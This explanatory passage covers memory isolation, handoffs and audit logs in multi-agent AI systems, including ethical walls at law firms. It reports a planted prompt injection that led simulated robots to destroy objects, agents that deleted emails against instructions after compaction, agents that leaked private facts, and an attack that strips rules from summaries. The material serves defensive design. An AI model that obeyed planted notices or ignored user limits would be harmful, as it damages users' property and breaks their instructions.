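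Errors can also build up inside the project. In the second week, the analyst assumes that Tarn will keep its largest customer, but two weeks later the team learns that the customer is leaving. A new chat may still draw on the old assumption, and the analyst has no list of project memories to check for it. Deleting the earlier chat would stop ChatGPT from using it, but the company would lose part of the record of how it reached its price. If the settings allow it, the analyst could instead archive the chat in a second project with project-only memory.

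Before the team makes an offer, the analyst could give the final spreadsheet and a written list of assumptions to an unpersonalised temporary chat and ask for an independent valuation. If several attempts give results clearly different from the project's figure, an old assumption may be the reason. The analyst should copy the results into the project by hand, because saving the temporary chat would turn it into a regular chat that ChatGPT could draw on when the analyst returns to the budget.

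## Agent teams that pass on results but not their full history

The analyst valuing Tarn Valves has to copy results between chats by hand. Agent software can pass results automatically within a single job. A coordinating agent splits up the work, starts a helper for each part, and receives a short result when the helper finishes. *SmoothAgent* (2026), a paper on speeding up such systems, describes the usual handoff, in which the coordinating agent writes an instruction for the sub-task and the software gives it to a helper with a clean context and its own tools.

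The bid forms suggested earlier for the freezer purchase could work this way. The coordinator would receive the completed form but not the 80-page bid it summarizes, and the helper would not see the coordinator's earlier conversation about Northgate. Fresh-context helpers keep the parts of a single job from affecting one another, whereas partitioned long-term stores keep information from passing between jobs.

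### Separate working memory

Operating systems separate programs in much the same way. Each running program, called a process, has its own working memory, which other processes normally can't read. Processes exchange data through the kernel, the core of the operating system. Pirch and colleagues apply this model to agents, treating the context window as working memory and the runtime as the kernel. They found that all four agents they examined break this separation, because each puts trusted instructions and untrusted data into the same context.

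The comparison with conventional programs is limited because a language model reads a message as text, so a sentence in a field called "findings" can still act as an instruction. A conventional program treats the message as data, and a programmer has decided what it does with each field. Separate contexts limit how much text reaches the coordinator, but that text can still contain harmful instructions.

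### How HyMem divides a research job

*HyMem*, published in August 2026, applies this separation to long research questions. Its planner keeps one context for the whole job. At each turn the planner can assign a search, send a difficult problem to a separate reasoning context, reorganise its memory, or answer the question.

| Part | What it receives | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Executor, which uses the tools | One task and notes on using the tools | Findings, evidence, sources, status and gaps |
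| Isolated reasoning | One problem, the stored memories and recent planner history | Conclusion, supporting facts, sources, confidence and assumptions |
| Memory management | Histories of the work so far and the old memories | Rewritten notes on progress, current goals and tool use |

The executor can work for up to ten turns. Before the executor writes its result, the software removes menus, duplicate passages and irrelevant text from the tool results. The software deletes the executor's context once the planner has the result, and does the same with the reasoning context. It also rewrites the memories at set points, such as after eight planner turns or three executor failures in a row.

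In one example, the question is when a three-time world half-marathon champion set a personal best over 10,000 metres. The executor identifies the runner as Tegla Loroupe, and a reasoning context checks the other clues in the question. The next search finds the time, 30:32.03, and reports that the date is missing. The planner then requests a search for that exact time, which leads to the World Championships race on 26 August 1999. To request this search, the planner needs the report of the missing date but not the pages from the earlier search.

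*HyMem* describes the problem it is trying to solve as a falling ratio:

ρ = |Z| / |C|

C is everything in the agent's context, and Z is the part that matters for planning, such as goals, constraints and verified facts. When an agent keeps everything in one context, search results pile up faster than useful facts, so ρ falls. HyMem's rule for preventing this is:

I(C′; X | R) ≈ 0

Here X is the raw record of a helper's work, R is the result it returns, and C′ is the planner's next context. The rule means that, once R is known, C′ should reveal almost nothing more about X. The software is meant to achieve this by controlling which messages can pass, but the researchers did not measure how much more C′ reveals.

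As with any structured handoff, a mistake in R still reaches the planner. Memory rewriting could also pass on errors, because it draws on the helpers' histories as well as the planner's. The reasoning context inherits the memories and part of the planner's history, so it isn't fully isolated either.

### Where the separation helped

The researchers compared HyMem with several other designs, including ReAct, which keeps all reasoning, actions and tool results in one context. They tested the designs on text questions from GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants, and on 150 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, which pairs difficult research questions with a fixed collection of documents.

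| Model and test | HyMem | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4, GAIA | 66.7% | 56.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4, BrowseComp-Plus | 61.3% | 56.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4, easy BrowseComp-Plus questions | 90.0% | 94.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4, hard BrowseComp-Plus questions | 30.0% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, GAIA | 33.0% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, BrowseComp-Plus | 25.3% | 32.0% |

On GAIA with DeepSeek-V4, HyMem's strongest competitor was ReSum, which periodically summarises a single context and scored 60.6%. HyMem helped most on hard questions and slightly reduced accuracy on easy ones. It also did worse than ReAct on BrowseComp-Plus with the smaller Qwen model. The researchers suggest that HyMem depends on a model's ability to follow the message formats and return reliable results.

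Separation accounts for only part of the gain. In a further test with DeepSeek-V4 on BrowseComp-Plus, removing the isolated reasoning context, which keeps clutter away from the planner, lowered accuracy from 63% to 58%. Removing memory management, which keeps a record of what the planner has already established, lowered it to 54%.

*HyMem* shows token use only in a chart and describes it as in a similar range to the other methods. (Tokens are the word fragments that models process and providers charge for.) The planner's context grows slowly, but the total across all contexts keeps growing. HyMem is therefore evidence that isolation can improve accuracy with similar token use, not that it saves tokens.

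### A planted notice in a robot kitchen

Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026), in *When Prompts Control Robots*, tested whether separate contexts could contain an attack. Two simulated robots, Alice and Bob, had to put bread, lettuce and a tomato in a fridge. In the standard design, one call to GPT-4o-mini includes both robots' observations and returns an action for each. The researchers added a false notice, to Alice's observations only, that a mug and an egg were contaminated and had to be destroyed immediately.

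With the shared call, Bob took at least one harmful action in three of five runs, although its own observations never mentioned the notice. When each robot had its own call, Bob took none in five runs. If the design made no difference, a split of three to none would occur about one time in twelve. Two other sets of five runs make the effect more convincing. In an earlier set with the shared call, Bob took harmful actions in every run. In a set with three robots and separate calls, neither of the robots without the notice took any.

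The separate calls stopped the spread because the notice was no longer in the prompt that chose Bob's actions. Alice's prompt still contained it, and her harmful actions rose from an average of 0.8 per run to 4.4, since the model could no longer assign the breaking to Bob. When the notice was in both robots' observations, Bob took harmful actions in all five runs even with separate calls.

The robots still shared a planner and a memory, so the attack could reach Bob through either one. In three of the five runs with separate calls, the planner read Alice's notice and gave Bob subtasks such as breaking the mug. Bob ignored them, apparently because its prompt also contained the original task. The researchers then wrote a notice that seemed to support that task by claiming that the egg was spreading salmonella to the bread and lettuce. The claim entered the shared memory in all five runs and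 appeared in Bob's stated reasons in four. In one run, Bob finished loading the fridge and then broke the egg.

When the robots shared a call, the notice affected only those listed later in the prompt. Nagaraja and colleagues suggest that when agents have to share a call, those that read untrusted material should go last. That would limit the spread but would not protect the agent reading the material.

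### Labels and summaries at the boundary

A coordinator has to read something from its helpers, so isolation can't remove every risk. Labeling what the helpers pass on can reduce the remaining risk. Argha's *Trustworthy Context Is Untrusted By Default* describes a test at the software company Arcade in which stored context began with a warning that another agent had written it and that it might be out of date. The warning cut one kind of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%.

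The Agentic AI Foundation's *Your agent's memory is a software supply chain* calls this a large improvement but "a terrible security boundary". Argha's summary doesn't name the models or give the number of runs, and Argha acknowledges in it that some kinds of attack remain unsolved. The result isn't directly comparable with the robot experiment, where separate calls kept the notice out of Bob's observations altogether.

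Labels are still useful for results that teams have to pass on. Arcade's design also records where each entry came from and links it to a fingerprint of the files it describes. If someone later changes a file, the software can detect that the entry may be out of date.

Summarising a helper's work doesn't reliably remove harmful influence either, because of the "memory laundering" mentioned earlier. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* measured this effect with 200 pairs of simulated online discussions. In one version of each pair the first agent was hostile, and in the other it was constructive. Later agents had neutral instructions and worked from a running summary and the message they were answering. The researchers measured the difference in how toxic the later messages were:

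gap = E[t | summary below 0.5, hostile start] − E[t | summary below 0.5, neutral start]

Toxicity is scored from 0 to 1, and the filter would flag a summary at 0.5. Every summary scored below that threshold. Even so, later messages averaged 0.141 after a hostile start and 0.001 after a neutral one, a gap of 0.140. Part of that gap came from the message being answered, but agents that saw only the summary still showed a gap of 0.097.

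Cleaning the finished summary left a gap of 0.086. Cleaning each message before it was summarised reduced the gap to less than 0.001, because the messages still contained insults that a filter could recognise. Summarising turned those insults into a mild description of a heated argument.

These results came from GPT-4o mini. Without any protection, the gap for Llama-3.1-8B was only 0.015, so the effect varies widely between models. The study measured hostility, not problems such as a supplier's exaggerated claims, but its advice to clean material before summarising it probably applies more widely. HyMem filters tool results before summarising them, but it filters for relevance, so a relevant false claim would pass.

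### An instruction missing from the summary

Compressing an agent's history removes clutter, but it can also remove something the next agent needs. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to review an inbox and suggest emails to delete, adding "don't act until I tell you to". The agent reads emails until its context exceeds 100,000 tokens. The software then replaces the history with a summary, a step called compaction, and prompts the agent to continue.

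In some runs, the summary included the plan to clean up the inbox but omitted the user's instruction to wait. The agent then deleted emails, which was a reasonable next step given what remained in its context, but the user had forbidden it. The same agent continued the work in these runs, but a separate helper that received only the summary would face the same problem.

The researchers ran this test 100 times with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The agent never deleted anything before compaction, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 runs. The summary kept the instruction in only 25 runs, and the agent deleted emails in two of them. In the 75 runs where the summary left the instruction out, the agent deleted emails in 28.

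*The Missing Boundary* (2026) provides evidence that omitting the user's limits from a summary, rather than shortening the context, causes agents to exceed their authority. Agents did so 87% of the time when the summary omitted those limits, but never when they had the full history or a summary that included the limits.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 269 constraints from 44 real coding sessions. The summaries kept about 81% of them, but dropped instructions about how to work or what not to do about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can often recover a lost description from the files it has already written, but it can't learn from a half-finished program that the user told it not to touch the live database.

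Similar losses occur when one agent briefs another. In *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), models built business agents through a coordinator and a coding helper that saw only the coordinator's written instructions. In about 10% of builds, the exact names of the input and output fields were lost in the handoff. Weaker models were affected most, and the strongest were unaffected. Claude Opus 5 scored higher with this split (55.7%) than in Anthropic's own coding tool (51.7%) when neither setup included instructions to optimise its work.

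An attacker could also cause such an omission. *Governance Decay* (2026) describes an attack that influences the summary so that it omits a legitimate rule. The paper's remedy, "constraint pinning", keeps the rules in place when the software compacts everything else. In the inbox case, software could copy the user's exact words into every handoff.

In the inbox test, the agent deleted emails in 13% of runs even when the researchers repeated the instruction after compaction. Because deletion is hard to reverse, a safer design would withhold the delete tool until the user approves.

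### What the extra steps cost

In *IsolateGPT*, Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024) measured how much time isolation adds. Their system gives each outside app its own model and context, and a central hub passes requests between apps with the user's permission. They compared it with a version where all apps share one context. The table shows the average time per request.

| Type of request | Shared context | Isolated apps | Added time |
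|---|---|---|---|
| No apps | 19.5 s | 21.4 s | 10% |
| One app | 32.0 s | 39.2 s | 22% |
| Several apps | 30.3 s | 65.3 s | 116% |
| Several apps working together | 24.7 s | 49.3 s | 99% |

About three-quarters of requests took less than 30% longer with isolation, but work involving several apps took roughly twice as long. Most of the delay came from extra planning and from finding the information each app needed. Isolation did not reduce the share of correct final answers on any test that used apps. On a sample of one-tenth of the requests, running with isolation cost 1.85 times as much as running without it.

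The prototype used an early version of GPT-4 and started every app from scratch, so current systems should be faster and cheaper. The test also granted all permissions automatically, whereas a real user would have to read and answer each request. In one example, isolation stopped a travel app from receiving details of the user's heart surgery, but the user then had to enter their name and email address again.

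Isolation can also save money. *RobotUse* (2026) compared a robot system that uses helpers to a single agent that did all the work in one continuous conversation. In 120 trials of each, the single agent used 4.9 times as many tokens and cost 2.4 times as much. It succeeded in 40.8% of trials, compared with 45.0% for the system with helpers.

The two results differ partly because the jobs differ in length. For a short request, writing instructions and starting helpers mostly adds work. In a long job, a single agent has to reprocess its growing history at every step, and using helpers avoids much of that. A company could estimate its own break-even point by running a sample of short and long jobs with and without helpers.

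### Reviewers with a fresh context

A helper can also review finished work without seeing how the first agent produced it. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reports that this works well at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Cognition's reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each set of code changes Devin submits, about 58% of them severe. According to Yan, the review works best when the two agents share no context beforehand. The reviewer then has less text to process and can question a choice that the coding agent accepted because the user asked for it.

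Cognition sells this product, and Yan gives no figures for a reviewer that shares the coding agent's context. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) makes this comparison directly. Song planted 150 errors in 30 items (code, technical documents and presentation scripts) and had Claude Opus 4.6 review the items under four conditions. The F1 scores below combine the share of planted errors the reviewer found with the share of its reports that were correct.

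| Review | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Fresh session with only the finished work | 28.6% |
| One review in the original session | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the original request as well | 23.8% |
| Second review in the original session | 21.7% |

A review in a fresh session clearly beat a second review in the original session, but its small lead over a single review in the original session could easily be due to chance. Song claimed a clear advantage in the first version of the paper, but the corrected version excludes one set of results that Song could not verify. The fresh reviewer also found only 27% of the planted errors. Reviews in the fresh sessions were in English, while those in the original session were in Korean. Song's results therefore support using a fresh context for a second review, but not relying on that review to catch most errors.

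Letting the reviewer change the work also adds the risk that it will break correct solutions. LeadDev's *Your AI-coding agents might need an org chart* (2026) reports an experiment in which OpenAI's Codex reviewed solutions by Claude. Codex fixed three failed solutions but broke 13 correct ones. The pass rate fell from 91.4% to 82.8%, and the cost more than doubled.

In Cognition's system, the coding agent checks the reviewer's findings against the user's instructions and its own earlier decisions, which prevents the reviewer from undoing something the user wanted. In the freezer purchase, a fresh reviewer might object that the cheapest bid lost because it had no record that the laboratory had rejected that freezer as too tall for the room. The coordinator could dismiss the objection only if it still had a record of that reason.

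### Recording decisions and their reasons

In *Context Anchoring*, Garg (2026), an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, finds that models tend to lose the reason for a decision before they lose the decision. For example, a model may retain the fact that a team chose a certain database, but propose a design that defeats the purpose of choosing it. Garg recommends keeping the reasons for decisions in a short document outside the conversation.

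Garg's example document, for a notification service, is under 50 lines long. It lists each decision with its reason and the rejected alternative, then the constraints, open questions and progress so far. At the start of the third session, sharing the document took 30 seconds and replaced about 45 minutes of explanation. This is one engineer's experience, not a controlled test, but the document's format addresses the gap seen in the inbox case, because "don't delete anything without approval" would have its own line under constraints.

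For the freezer purchase, the record might show that the laboratory rejected a model because it was 12 centimetres too tall. If the laboratory moves to another room, a later reader can see that this reason may no longer apply. An entry with only "model rejected" would leave out the reason and could distort the next purchase, as "prefers Northgate" could.

The record is only a partial remedy. Someone has to notice that a decision matters, write it down correctly and update it when circumstances change. Any mistake in the record also passes to every helper that reads it. Helpers should therefore receive only the entries relevant to their task, and a reviewer could first judge the work without the record and then check any objections against the record.

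Structured handoffs create an audit problem when the software discards a helper's context, as HyMem does, and a decision record doesn't solve that problem either. A company that may need to defend a purchase should save each helper's instructions, sources and full transcript in a log that later runs can't read.

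## Law firms: keeping clients' matters apart and proving it

Law firms have particular reason to keep such logs, because a court can ask a firm to prove that one client's confidential information never reached the lawyers working for another. Lawyers call each case or deal a matter. An ethical wall is a set of procedures that prevents the people on one matter from getting another client's confidential information. A firm may need one when it hires a partner who used to represent the other side, or when it advises both a company's buyer and one of that company's competitors.

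*Agents and Ethical Walls* (Pereyra, 2026) traces ethical walls to the American Bar Association's model rules on confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Pereyra co-founded Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms. If a wall fails, a court can disqualify the whole firm from the case, clients can sue for malpractice, and the state bar can discipline the lawyers. Firms usually maintain walls with conflict-checking software, access lists in their document systems, and written notices to the people they have screened.

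### Why agents strain a wall

Folder permissions control who can open which files. When a lawyer asks an agent to review a buyer's promises in a purchase agreement, the agent may choose 50 documents to read, and the lawyer may never see the list. Some of the documents may be misfiled or concern a different company with a similar name. Pereyra points out that a lawyer who opens such a file can recognise the mistake and stop, but an agent processes whatever it retrieves. In Pereyra's view, the breach occurs when the agent reads the file, even if the lawyer never sees the result.

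A file's access list also doesn't control the summaries an agent writes from the file or what it saves to memory. If an agent reads a confidential file and notes that the seller would accept $40 million, it could use that note weeks later on a matter on the other side of an ethical wall. A lawyer who knew the seller's price could decline the second assignment.

Agents are also harder to supervise. Pereyra estimates that a junior associate reviews 30 to 50 documents a day, few enough for a senior lawyer to realistically check. An agent can process hundreds in minutes.

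Intapp, which sells the wall software that many large American firms use, describes a leak that can happen even if the agent makes no mistake. A lawyer copies a matter's documents into a shared AI workspace and invites a colleague whom the firm has screened from that matter. The document system still blocks the colleague from the original files but has no control over the copies. Intapp and Harvey both profit from concern about such leaks, and neither company's account identifies a firm where one has happened.

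Bar authorities put the responsibility on lawyers. Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use Best Practices Under Existing Professional Conduct Rules* says that AI creates no new ethical duties but changes the setting in which the old ones apply. The State Bar of California's trustees approved the *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* on 14 May 2026, according to the bar's *Ethics & Technology Resources*. The guidance replaces a 2023 version and covers agents at the request of the state's Supreme Court. Lawyers must understand how far an agent can act on its own and "the data sources it may access", as quoted in the Daily Journal's *New guidance, proposed rule changes on generative AI in legal practice*.

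### How Harvey and Intapp enforce a wall

Pereyra's framework, published in March 2026, makes the matter the security boundary. An agent working on a matter can open only that matter's documents, conversations and drafts. The AI product takes its access restrictions from the firm's existing systems, so staff don't have to maintain a second set. It also fails closed, skipping any document it can't confirm as permitted and flagging the uncertainty. Pereyra says document systems often let a person in when the rules are unclear and log the access for later review.

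Harvey and Intapp released an integration of this kind in July 2026. A firm's compliance team creates or changes a wall in Intapp, and Harvey copies the policy automatically. Harvey (2026) says it then enforces the policy across its chats, document stores, review tables and shared workspaces. It blocks access to any resource when it can't confirm permission. According to Intapp, Harvey can't create, edit or delete the walls. Firms need Intapp's cloud product and a separate licence for the integration.

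Intapp logs how each wall was set up and where the policy came from, while Harvey logs every policy update it receives, every access attempt and every enforcement action. Intapp says a firm can show which policy governed Harvey at a given moment, down to the time of the last update. That time could matter because a wall created at 10:00 has no effect in Harvey until the next update. Neither company's announcement gives the interval between updates.

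Failing closed doesn't catch a misfiled document. If someone saves Client A's memo in Client B's matter, the system lets Client B's team read it. Owner labels have the same weakness, and So and colleagues found that they stopped working when they named the wrong person.

Flagging a skipped document can also reveal confidential information. A lawyer who saw a notice that the agent couldn't open "Project Tarn: draft offer" would learn that a client is planning a bid. It would be safer to tell the lawyer only that the search was incomplete and to send the details to compliance staff.

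### Memory that follows the lawyer

Harvey announced its memory feature in January 2026 and released it in early access that August, with general availability planned within weeks. The feature stores standing instructions, such as a preferred drafting style or a reminder that the lawyer can practise only in New York. Harvey's *Memory is Here* (2026) describes memory that is limited to the individual user. Harvey saves an entry when the lawyer asks or when a prompt indicates a preference, and shows a card with what it has saved. It cites any entry that shapes an answer, and users can edit or delete entries.

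This scope keeps one lawyer's memories away from colleagues, but it doesn't separate that lawyer's own matters. One of Harvey's sample memories is an instruction to keep emails to a certain client's general counsel under 150 words. That is harmless, but a lawyer could also save "accept a liability cap of twice the fees" while negotiating for one client. If Harvey used that entry in a draft for another client, the draft could contain bad advice and reveal the first client's position. The lawyer might notice from the citation that the entry had been used.

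Harvey's user memory is therefore less strict than Pereyra's framework, which ties all work to a matter. Harvey says it is building memory limited to a shared workspace, so that context stays with the right matter or project. It says memory for a whole organisation will follow.

Thomson Reuters, which sells a rival product called CoCounsel, proposes setting the boundary when the system writes each memory. In *Why legal agentic memory systems need a fiduciary standard*, Misra and Kapoor describe software that uses the matter's own data to determine which matter a record may be used in, labels the record with that matter, and checks the label at every read. The model has no part in the decision. They claim that this makes a leak across matters impossible, but that is true only if the matter's data are correct. They describe this design as a direction for the product, and they ask lawyers how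 widely memory should be shared, from a single matter to the whole organisation.

### Can a model be trusted to withhold?

A simpler design would give one agent all the firm's information and tell it what to keep private. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of judgement in 265 invented workplace scenarios, including hospital discharges and assigning IT tasks, but none about a law firm. Every task could be decided correctly without improper disclosure. To schedule a meeting, for example, an agent may need to know that someone is busy from 10 to 11, but not that they have a medical appointment.

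Each scenario labels which facts the task needs and which users may see each fact. The researchers tested eight models under a strong privacy instruction in three arrangements. In one, a single agent held all the users' information. In the other two, each user had an agent that started with only that user's information, and the agents exchanged messages either through a coordinator or directly. The table gives averages across the eight models, run without long-term memory.

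| Arrangement | Inappropriate facts passed on | Restricted facts that reached the wrong user | Needed facts gathered | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with everything | 36.8% | 100%, by definition | 96.0% | 71.9% |
| Separate agents with a coordinator | 26.4% | 15.3% | 70.0% | 48.9% |
| Separate agents with direct messages | 19.0% | 16.3% | 56.9% | 53.4% |

The rates in the first two columns count a fact as leaked if it leaked in any of three runs. Newer and stronger models still leaked facts. With access to everything, Claude Fable 5.1 made the most correct decisions (83.3%) but passed on 40.3% of the inappropriate facts. GPT-6 Astra passed on the fewest, 19.3%. These leak rates count inappropriate facts that the agent gathered for its decision, some of which might not have appeared in a final answer.

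When GPT-5.6 Sol had access to everything, it passed on some kinds of facts far more often than others. It passed on only 0.2% of personal facts unrelated to the task, but 35.7% of private details attached to useful facts and 42.9% of facts that looked relevant but should not have affected the decision. Information behind an ethical wall often resembles the last kind. For example, an opponent's settlement limit is relevant to a negotiation, but the firm must not use it.

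The best filter on the agent's output cut GPT-5.6 Sol's leak rate from 24.8% to about 6%, but the share of needed facts that the agent supplied also fell, from 97.0% to 77.9%. In the arrangement with direct messages, giving agents both private and shared memory led to a 14 to 25 percentage point increase in the share of needed facts gathered. Exposure to the wrong users also rose, from 15–28% to 36–50%, depending on the privacy instruction.

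Some of these leaks are debatable, because human reviewers agreed only 80.6% of the time with the benchmark's labels for who may see a fact. PiSAs also doesn't test an ethical wall, because its agents could message one another without restriction. Still, a firm could not defend a wall that failed at similar rates. It needs access controls that keep walled information from reaching the model and block messages and shared memory between the two sides.

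### A court asks where a sentence came from

Suppose a law firm once advised Orrin Marine on a bank loan and now represents Calder Pumps in a dispute with Orrin. Orrin consented on the condition that the firm wall off the loan file. The firm files a brief, drafted with an AI agent's help, stating that Orrin knew by June 2023 that its pump seals were failing. Orrin asks the court to disqualify the firm, arguing that this date appears only in a confidential memo in the loan file. The firm believes the agent found the date in an engineer's email that Calder supplied.

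Pereyra argues that firms need to log every document an agent retrieves, every context window and every session. To answer Orrin, the log would have to include the following.

| Record | What it should contain | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The full text sent to the model at each step, with the source and version of every document | Whether the model received the email, the memo or both |
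| Memory version | The entries retrieved, and a copy of the store as it stood during the run | Whether an entry based on the memo supplied the date |
| Permissions | The wall in force, its last update, the user's access rights and any blocked requests | Whether the agent could open the loan file, and whether it tried |
| Model version | The model, its settings, its standing instructions and its tools | Whether the firm can repeat the run |
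| Outputs | Every draft, tool call, memory write and human edit | When the date first appeared, and who or what added it |

Human edits matter because a lawyer, rather than the AI, may have typed the date. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that current logs mostly record system events, such as inputs, outputs and tool calls, while many serious failures come from how people delegate and oversee work.

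If the log shows that the email reached the model and the memo did not, the firm has good evidence that the agent didn't get the date from the memo. It would still need evidence that its people didn't pass the date on, since someone from the loan team could have mentioned it in conversation. A list of sources beside the agent's answer would be much weaker evidence than the log, because such lists can be incomplete, as ChatGPT's are.

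If the memo did reach the model, the firm could use a paired-run test to estimate its influence:

influence = P(date in draft | all inputs) − P(date in draft | all inputs except the memo)

The firm might produce 20 drafts with the memo and 20 without it. If the date appeared in 18 drafts with the memo and 17 without it, the email would probably have supplied the date anyway. If it appeared in 18 with the memo and only 2 without it, the memo would be the likely source. Even a favourable result might not satisfy the court, because the agent had still read a document it should not have opened. The test also sends the memo to a model again, so someone outside the Calder team should run it. The test may be impossible if the vendor has withdrawn the March version of the model.

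A clean lane makes it much easier for a firm to prove that it kept clients' matters apart. The firm can use the record to show that the run inherited no context. The inputs are a fixed list of documents that someone chose, so the firm can give the court that list without reconstructing what a search might have found.

If the memory store changes over time, the firm may not be able to answer. A note that Orrin's seals failed in mid-2023 could enter the store in January and shape the brief in March. The software could merge it with other notes in April, and a lawyer could delete the result in May. By October, the store would contain no trace of it. The firm would need a copy from March, which the vendor may no longer hold. A digital signature could show that nobody had altered the saved copy, but not that the copy was complete.

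### Keeping records and deleting them

A lawyer who drafts a brief in a temporary chat may have excluded all memory from the session, but will have trouble proving it in court months later without a log.

Any such log is a new store of confidential material. If it contains every context window, it holds copies of Calder's documents, and the staff who audit all the firm's logs can read material from both sides of every wall. The firm could instead record each document's identifier, version and fingerprint (a code computed from its contents) and leave the text in the document system. This reduces copying, but once someone deletes the original, the firm can no longer repeat the run.

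Saved conversations can also become evidence against a client. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) ruled on about 31 documents that federal agents had seized from a fraud defendant's home, which recorded his exchanges with Claude. Heppner had used Claude on his own initiative to outline a defence, and later shared the results with his lawyers. The court held that neither attorney-client privilege nor the protection for lawyers' preparatory work applied, because Claude is not a lawyer, Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose the data to others, and Heppner's lawyers had not directed the work.

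The ruling is more useful as a warning about where a client's information goes than as a lesson in building ethical walls, which is how Misra and Kapoor treat it. It doesn't address walls between matters or long-term memory. Rakoff wrote that if counsel had directed the use of Claude, the software "might arguably" have functioned like a professional working as the lawyer's agent. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) notes that the decision also leaves open lawyers' own use of AI and the use of non-public tools, and contrasts it with a Michigan ruling about a party who had no lawyer and used ChatGPT. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the ruling flawed and warn that it threatens access to legal services. A firm therefore can't be sure whether privilege protects its AI logs.

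California's new guidance bars lawyers from entering confidential information into AI without the client's informed consent to the risks, according to Wilson Elser's *California State Bar Issues 2026 Ethics Guidance on AI Use*. A firm that keeps detailed logs should tell the client about them when it asks for that consent, including how long it will keep them. Otherwise Calder may not learn that the logs contain copies of its documents until the case ends and it asks for their return or deletion. If Orrin's challenge is still pending then, the firm may have to preserve those copies as evidence.

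The EU's AI Act also requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this duty to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. Most systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly.

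These rules probably won't cover an assistant that drafts briefs for a private firm, because the legal uses in Annex III concern courts and dispute resolution. Following them also wouldn't guarantee an answer to Orrin. *Article 12*, reproduced in full on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets a minimum list of fields only for remote biometric identification and doesn't mention memory versions.

Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law requires something different. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* shows that the article specifically mentions data protection law as a possible exception, so conflicts between retention and deletion have to be settled case by case. In the Calder brief, logs kept for six months from March could have been deleted in September, before the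 firm had to explain the missing memory entry in October. A firm would do better to set a retention period for each matter based on how long someone could challenge the work, and to suspend deletion as soon as a dispute begins.

### What the wall leaves out of the work

Pereyra accepts that an agent that skips uncertain documents may produce less complete work. Matter-level isolation also prevents an agent from reusing knowledge that would help other clients. Misra and Kapoor describe a senior litigator who has learned how to prepare a challenge to a court's jurisdiction. The litigator first checks whether later cases have undermined the main precedents, then looks at the judge's record on such motions, and finally considers which cases the opponent will cite. If an agent's memory of this method stays within one matter, the agent has to learn it again on the next.

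One proposal is to record what the agent did on each matter and what happened afterwards, such as whether a clause remained in the signed document. When an approach has worked often enough, a knowledge manager could approve it as a written method for use on other matters. Numbering each version would let an auditor see which one a run had followed.

This proposal conflicts with Misra and Kapoor's claim that knowledge never crosses between matters, because someone or something has to read records from many matters to find a pattern in them. They leave open who should approve a method and whether teams should share it. Some methods are safe to share, such as checking first whether a precedent is still good law, but others reveal a client's position even without a name. If the firm has handled only two sales of pump manufacturers, a note that sellers in that industry usually give way on warranties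 could expose both clients.

The wall can also hide information that isn't secret. Suppose another team in the firm has learned that the judge in Calder's case strikes out expert reports longer than 30 pages. The judge's orders are public, but the team's note about them is in a walled matter. Calder's agent can't find the note, so the firm either pays someone to discover the rule again or risks filing a report that is too long. A librarian could add the orders to a collection that every matter can read, but only if the first team remembers to tell the librarian about them.

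## What isolation costs: an experiment with private and pooled memory

The law firm could safely share the judge's page limit with every team, but sharing a client's position on warranties would expose that client. In September 2026, Hu and colleagues published ShareMem, a memory system that tries to separate shareable information from private information automatically. They compared it with four other memory arrangements on the same tasks, so their results also show what an agent loses when it works with less memory.

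| Arrangement | User's own preferences | User's own procedures | Other users' procedures | Other users' preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | No | No | No | No |
| Preferences only | Yes | No | No | No |
| Private memory | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Everything pooled | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ShareMem | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

### Sharing the method but not the preferences

A ShareMem procedure describes how to do a type of task and which preferences to look up, but leaves the preferences blank. For a drinks order, the steps might be to look up the user's preferred temperature and delivery address, choose a matching option, and check the order before paying. The user's actual preferences, such as "extra ice", stay in their own store.

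After a user's agent finishes a task, a model decides whether the work contains a lesson worth adding to that user's private procedures. It is instructed to replace every name, address, date, price and preference with a placeholder. If it changes the private procedures, a second step can add, rewrite or remove an entry in the shared pool, or leave the pool unchanged.

When a new task arrives, the agent receives up to five procedures from the private and shared collections combined, and up to ten of the user's preferences. It can search the preferences again as it works. The software limits these searches to that user's store, and the agent can't override the limit.

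The barrier around procedures is weaker because, like the sanitiser in the clinical database study, it depends on a model recognising what to remove. In the freezer purchase, a shared procedure should tell the agent to compare running costs and look up the buyer's deadline, but it would still mention Northgate if the model failed to remove the name.

### Results on three benchmarks

Hu and colleagues tested four models on three benchmarks. In Mind2Web, agents must choose the right action at each step of a task on recorded web pages. The researchers divided the data among 20 simulated users so that no user's private memory covered the website in the test. VitaBench 2.0 has 771 delivery, travel and in-store tasks for 56 users, and the agent passes a task only if it meets every requirement. MemoryCode tests whether an agent follows coding rules, such as how to name functions, that a user gave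 in earlier sessions.

The table shows the percentage of correct steps for Mind2Web, the percentage of successful tasks for VitaBench, and a score out of 100 for MemoryCode. Mind2Web involves no personal preferences, so two of the arrangements don't apply to it.

| Benchmark and model | No memory | Preferences only | Private memory | Everything pooled | ShareMem |
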